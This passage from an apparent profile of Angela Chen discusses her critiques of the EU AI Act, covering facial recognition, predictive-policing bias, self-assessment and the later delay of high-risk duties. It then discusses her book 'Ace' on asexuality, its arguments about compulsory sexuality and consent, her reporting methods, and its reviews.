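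This is narrower than the draft, but it does not resolve Chander's first objection, since counter-terrorism remains an exception and the Act does not cover national security. The ban also applies only to live identification by police. The Act classes searching recorded footage as a high-risk use and permits it under conditions. A shop that scans its customers for its own purposes is subject mainly to the GDPR.

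#### Bias and its context

Chander argued more generally that governments should ban predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. Because these systems operate amid racial and class inequality, she said, no technical change or better dataset could prevent discriminatory results. She concluded that "the bias debate can be a little bit obscuring", disagreeing with the many people who believe that removing bias from the systems would stop them from sending too many police to poor and minority neighbourhoods.

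Suppose police patrol one district more heavily than another with the same amount of crime. They will make more arrests there, and software trained on arrest records will send them back. Engineers could correct the records, but the police would still decide which offences to look for and what to do when they arrived, decisions that a debate about the dataset alone leaves out.

The argument is a strong reply to the claim that fixing the data is enough, but it does not by itself justify a ban. Officers who plan patrols without software work amid the same inequality, so a ban would help only if the software made matters worse, for example by making an old prejudice look like a neutral calculation. Measuring bias still matters for someone like Robert Williams, whom police arrested because of a false match. The Green European Journal's headline, "Automating Bias?", emphasized the word that Chander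 had warned about.

The final Act partly matches Chander's position. It bans predictions that a particular person will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits, but it allows forecasts about places. Chander had also complained that the draft did not ban software said to recognise race, disability or gender identity. The Act bans using biometric data to sort people by race and some other traits, such as religion and sexual orientation, but not by disability or gender identity.

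Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, supports Chander's view of the law as a whole. She argues that the Act is a product-safety regulation that treats bias as a technical problem and is "ill-suited" to preventing discrimination in the legal sense. But she also points out that the EU's existing non-discrimination laws still apply, so the Act does not have to prevent discrimination on its own.

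#### Self-assessment and the delay

Under the draft, most developers of high-risk systems would check their own compliance with the rules. Chander thought this defeated the purpose of calling a system high-risk, because the people who profit from it would decide whether it was acceptable. She wanted outside checks. She also said the draft mostly governed the relationship between companies that make AI and organisations that use it, and did too little for the people it is used on.

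The Commission said in the memorandum published with the draft that it wanted to limit the rules to the minimum needed to deal with the risks, without holding back innovation or making AI products much more expensive. It defended self-assessment by arguing that AI was changing quickly and that few people yet had the expertise to audit it. It also argued that a few public interests, such as finding a missing child, could outweigh the danger live facial recognition posed to people's rights.

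Auditors were in short supply in 2021, but that was a better reason to phase in outside checks than to leave them out. The final Act still relies on self-assessment for most high-risk uses outside regulated products, though it gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI, which goes some way towards what Chander wanted. *Summary* (Villegas Bravo, 2024) describes the Act's basic structure as prohibited, high-risk, and low or no-risk systems, so the limit that Kaltheuner criticised in Chen's white paper story also remained.

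The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. Jahangir (2025) reported that the Commission considered the changes necessary to put the laws into practice, while civil society groups called the package the "biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". The Irish Examiner reported that businesses had complained that overlapping rules made it harder to compete with American and Asian rivals.

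In 2026, the EU adopted the package's amendment to the AI Act, which postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The bans on emotion AI at work and on most live facial recognition by police remain in force. But the high-risk duties do not yet apply to police who search recorded footage or shops that use emotion AI on their customers.

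## The book "Ace" and what she says about writing it

Chen wrote much of *Ace* while on staff at The Verge and then MIT Technology Review. Beacon Press published it on 15 September 2020, and the paperback came out on 14 September 2021, according to Penguin Random House's catalogue page for the book. Its eleven chapters combine reporting, cultural criticism and memoir. Chen describes other aces' lives and parts of her own, and examines what novels and television teach people about sex. One example, which she retold to the physicist Sean Carroll in *Angela Chen on Asexuality in a Sex-Preoccupied World*, comes from the medical drama *House*. The title character refuses to believe that a woman is asexual, and he turns out to be right. She is pretending for the sake of her husband, whose lack of interest in sex is caused by a brain tumour.

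Priyanka Ray of Beacon Press exaggerated in *A Q&A with Angela Chen* when she introduced *Ace* as the first book of its kind to examine asexuality in depth. Julie Sondra Decker had already written *The Invisible Orientation*, an introduction to the subject, and the podcast Reading Women lists it among Chen's recommendations, along with two academic books. Chen was more accurate when she told Carroll that hers was "one of the first ones".

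### What asexuality is

Chen defines sexual attraction, which aces do not experience, as wanting to have sex with a specific person for physical reasons. She distinguishes it from celibacy, which is the behaviour of abstaining from sex, and from sex drive, which is a desire for release that need not involve anyone else. An ace can therefore have a sex drive. One interviewee compared hers to an itch on her arm, which she would scratch herself rather than ask someone to come over and do it. Many aces also fall in love, while people who are aromantic do not experience romantic attraction.

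An ace may have sex, and enjoy it, because it brings them closer to a partner. Other aces are indifferent to sex or repulsed by it.

Chen uses her own history to show how easily people miss these distinctions. At fourteen she read a definition of asexuality, took it to mean people who hate sex, and decided it didn't apply to her. She and her friends called people "hot", but she realised much later that her friends felt a physical pull, while she was expressing a preference about looks. In her early twenties, her boyfriend told her that everyone was sexually attracted to everyone else all the time. She explained in proto.life's *What is Asexuality?* (2020) that this made her jealous, because she imagined he felt the same love for all those people that she felt for him.

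This experience is also why Chen thinks the share of people who are ace is much higher than the usual estimate of 1 per cent. For years, she would not have chosen "asexual" on a form herself. That is a good reason to expect an undercount, but it does not show how large it is.

### Compulsory sexuality

Chen calls the assumption that every normal person wants sex "compulsory sexuality". People who hold this assumption see a lack of interest in sex as unnatural and believe that anyone without that interest is missing something essential. According to MEL Magazine's *How Asexuals Could Change Our Idea of Desire*, the term is adapted from the poet Adrienne Rich's "compulsory heterosexuality". Chen did not introduce it to the study of asexuality. *New Dimensions, New Directions* (Carroll and Wenzel, 2025) describes it as widely adopted among scholars and cites a use from 2015.

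Chen told Elia J. Ayoub in *What Asexuality Says About Society w/ Angela Chen* that the assumption is about wanting sex rather than having it. A single person who has not had sex for years still meets the expectation if they would like to. Chen's argument therefore also applies to people who experience sexual attraction, whom aces call allosexual, or "allo". If some healthy people never feel sexual attraction, then desire that is lower than average or has faded with age is not in itself a sign of illness, repression or a failing relationship.

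Men face a particular version of this pressure because many people treat pursuing sex as proof of manhood. A trans man told Chen that people accepted his sexual hesitancy before his transition but told him to "get out there" afterwards. She also knows men whose experiences match those of ace men but who prefer to think they have a medical problem. A disorder might be curable, and expecting a cure lets a man keep thinking of himself as a "real man".

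Chen thinks one strain of sex-positive feminism has overcorrected. It rightly attacked the shaming of women who have sex, but it left some women feeling that they had to have adventurous sex to count as liberated. Chen, who is a feminist, wants celibacy and frequent sex to be equally acceptable, without bringing back the old shame.

Chen argues that nobody gives up any part of their consent by entering a relationship. Most people agree that anyone may refuse sex with a stranger, but many expect a person who refuses a partner to have a good enough reason, such as illness or stress, and Chen rejects that expectation. She also objects to calling the partner with less desire "broken". She told Kendra Winchester in *What Sex Positivity Misses About Asexuality* that the problem is incompatibility, since two people with equally low desire would have nothing to fix.

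Chen concludes that the two partners' preferences should have equal weight. Her principle of consent rules out reading this as a compromise in which the reluctant partner has some unwanted sex. The two ideas are consistent if equal weight applies to who has to adapt and whether the couple should stay together, while either person can always refuse sex. Chen accepts that someone who needs sex in a relationship is free to leave.

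Chen makes a related argument about the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which includes disorders of low sexual desire. In the late 2000s, a task group recommended an exception for people who identify as asexual. Chen told Carroll that this was like calling homosexuality healthy in people who identify as gay but a disorder in anyone else attracted to their own sex. The comparison is not exact, because the diagnosis also requires distress. But a person may be distressed because a partner has told them that their desire is too low, and the exception wouldn't help them if they don't identify as asexual.

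### Hunter's marriage

Hunter, one of the men in the book, grew up in a religious community where nobody talked about sex except to warn against temptation. Chen told his story to Eliza Brewer of the literary magazine The Common in *Asexual Liberation*. Hunter learned that sex would be his reward if he stayed pure until he married a woman. He also learned from popular films that sex was good and cool. He followed the rules and married, but sex was not as wonderful as he had expected, and he began to wonder whether he was really an adult, or the man he was supposed to be.

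Hunter's community forbade sex outside marriage but still treated sexual desire as universal. Its warnings against temptation assumed that everyone felt tempted, and sex can be a reward only for people who want it. Hunter's indifference looked like virtue before his wedding, because nobody could tell whether he was resisting desire or had none, but it looked like failure afterwards. Publishers Weekly's 2020 review of *Ace* quotes a line about a Christian man, presumably Hunter, who had not considered "that lust might not be a struggle at all".

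Like Hunter, many interviewees told Chen that they struggled with feeling childish without knowing where they had learned to feel that way. In an essay for the bookseller Powell's, Chen (2020) suggested that stories were partly responsible. Her example was Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials*, in which every person has a daemon, an animal form of the soul that keeps changing shape until the person grows up. The two young protagonists' daemons stop changing after a scene of sexual and romantic awakening. Chen had accepted this detail until she heard someone joke about whether an asexual person's daemon would keep changing shape forever.

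Hunter's story shows how the assumption can hurt someone, but not how often it does. An allosexual man could also find married sex disappointing after such a promise and blame himself, which would support Chen's claim that the pressure also affects people who aren't ace. She has less evidence for that wider claim because she mainly interviewed aces.

### How she worked

Chen told Kirin McCrory, in *Why Aren't There More Books About Asexuals?*, that she had seen asexuality discussed only on Tumblr or in dense academic books that cost $300. The articles she read seemed superficial, partly because writers had to use the first third of each one to explain what asexuality was and that it was not a joke or a disorder. She thought a book would give her room to go further.

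Chen was slightly reluctant to write the book. She told Carroll that she liked to write about science, technology and biotech and was not a natural writer on sex and gender. Her degree was in comparative literature from the University of California, San Diego, according to Carroll's page. This makes it more likely that she was the Wall Street Journal intern from that university in 2013.

Chen always knew that she would have to do reporting for the book. She told Nneka McGuire of The Lily, a Washington Post publication, that she wanted to show how many ways there are to be asexual, which her own life by definition could not do. She interviewed nearly 100 aces by the most common count, though Publishers Weekly says more than 100 and MEL Magazine refers to "hundreds of interviews".

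Chen learned few new facts about asexuality from the interviews, because she had already done a lot of research and belonged to the community. But they changed how she felt about being ace. She had assumed that feeling defensive was part of being ace, and then she met people who did not care what allos (people who are not asexual) thought.

With so few other books available, Chen felt "enormous pressure" to be thorough, although she knew even ten books could not cover every ace experience. She decided from the beginning to write about race and disability, which she said even the ace community sometimes avoided. In the community's early years, some members wanted to keep asexuality separate from illness and trauma, so they argued that disabled people and survivors of sexual assault could not be asexual. Leaving those people out of the book would have repeated the exclusion.

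The chapters on race include the account of a Black woman who told Chen that she had begun to think she was asexual and then noticed that the other aces she saw were white. She wondered whether she was really ace or was reacting against racist stereotypes of Black women as hypersexual. She had few Black aces to discuss it with.

Chen covered so much in *Ace* that she had to leave out other material, including her research on the idea of sexual awakening and her conversation with Alison Moore, a co-author of a history of frigidity. Moore told her about *The Bachelor Girl*, a 1922 French novel that links its heroine's lack of desire to her ambition.

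Chen checked her facts carefully because she felt responsible to people who had been open with her. She told Carroll that she criticised parts of the ace community but did not see *Ace* as "a gotcha book". She also thought that being ace gave her an understanding that a reporter "parachuting into a community" would lack. But a reporter who belongs to a group has an interest in how the group looks, and Chen noticed this in herself when deciding how much of her own story to tell.

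Chen was used to writing personal essays, so disclosure worried her less than how readers would see her. She wanted to be a good role model and feared that readers would think her a killjoy, but her early thoughts about asexuality had sometimes been judgmental, and she was still ambivalent about parts of it. During revision, she decided she had to stop managing what readers thought of her, because otherwise the result would be "PR for yourself", so she included the less flattering moments.

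Since then she has also changed how she gives interviews. She used to answer when podcast hosts began by asking what asexuality was, but she came to feel that this treated the whole audience as allosexual. She now asks interviewers to explain the basics themselves. In Anne Helen Petersen's *We Are More Than a Lesson*, she criticised coverage that falls into a "trivia trap", in which readers memorise a definition and never think about what it implies for them.

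### Reviews

*Are Straight People OK?* (Mlotek, 2020) is a New York Times review of *Ace* and two other books on love and sexuality. The publisher quotes the review as calling *Ace* a "[thoughtful] combination of reportage, cultural criticism and memoir" and praising Chen's honesty. The square brackets are the publisher's, so "thoughtful" may not be Mlotek's word. Mlotek's comment that the writing "attempts the difficult balance between proof and emotion" is a little more reserved.

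NPR (2020) included *Ace* among more than 380 titles on its list of the year's best books. The American Library Association gave it a more selective honour, naming it a top-ten title on a list of 48 LGBTQ books, according to Beacon Press' *Ace*.

Beacon also quotes Library Journal calling the book "a thoughtful look" at asexuality. An extract on Book Marks' page for *Ace*, almost certainly from the same review, calls it thoughtful "if occasionally unfocused" and suggests that its later chapters range too widely for some readers. This was probably a drawback of Chen's decision to cover so much.

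Publishers Weekly was harsher, calling the book "well-intentioned yet muddled". The reviewer thought that Chen captured the full range of asexuality and portrayed her subjects sensitively, but that her "hyper-focus on categorical minutiae" undermined her aim of transcending labels. The reviewer also said that her analogies often failed and that non-aces would probably remain confused. The review appeared on 1 June 2020, before the book was published and while it had an earlier subtitle, so Chen may have revised some passages afterwards.

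Chen has been accused of contradiction, but her stated aims are largely consistent. She hopes that people will eventually need no label to justify what they want, but thinks labels are useful until then because they help people find information and one another. She compared the word "asexual" to "materials science", which is much easier to search for than a field somewhere between chemistry and physics. In her favourable review, *Ace*, Ariel Kim quotes Chen's description of asexuality as "a political label with a practical purpose". Chen is content with "ace" and does not use the narrower terms.

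This does not make the terminology easier to follow. MEL Magazine's writer found it potentially "dizzying" for newcomers, though ultimately helpful.

Publishers Weekly singled out Chen's analogy between sex and eating crackers. Someone who neither craves nor dislikes crackers can still enjoy eating them as part of a social ritual. McGuire admired Chen's food metaphors, but Chen told Carroll that she didn't like using them, though she found them convenient. The analogy explains why someone might enjoy sex without feeling sexual attraction, but it is less useful for the book's arguments about consent because it leaves out the other person's wishes.

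The prediction that non-aces would stay confused is harder to assess. Chen says parents and partners of aces have written to say the book helped them, but readers who gave up on it had less reason to write. The reviewer also divided readers into aces, who would see themselves in the book, and non-aces, who would not understand it. McCrory belonged to neither group when she came across an excerpt on BuzzFeed in July 2020. She had once told a friend that she had "weird" views on sex but was not asexual, and Chen's account of making the same mistake helped her realise she was asexual.
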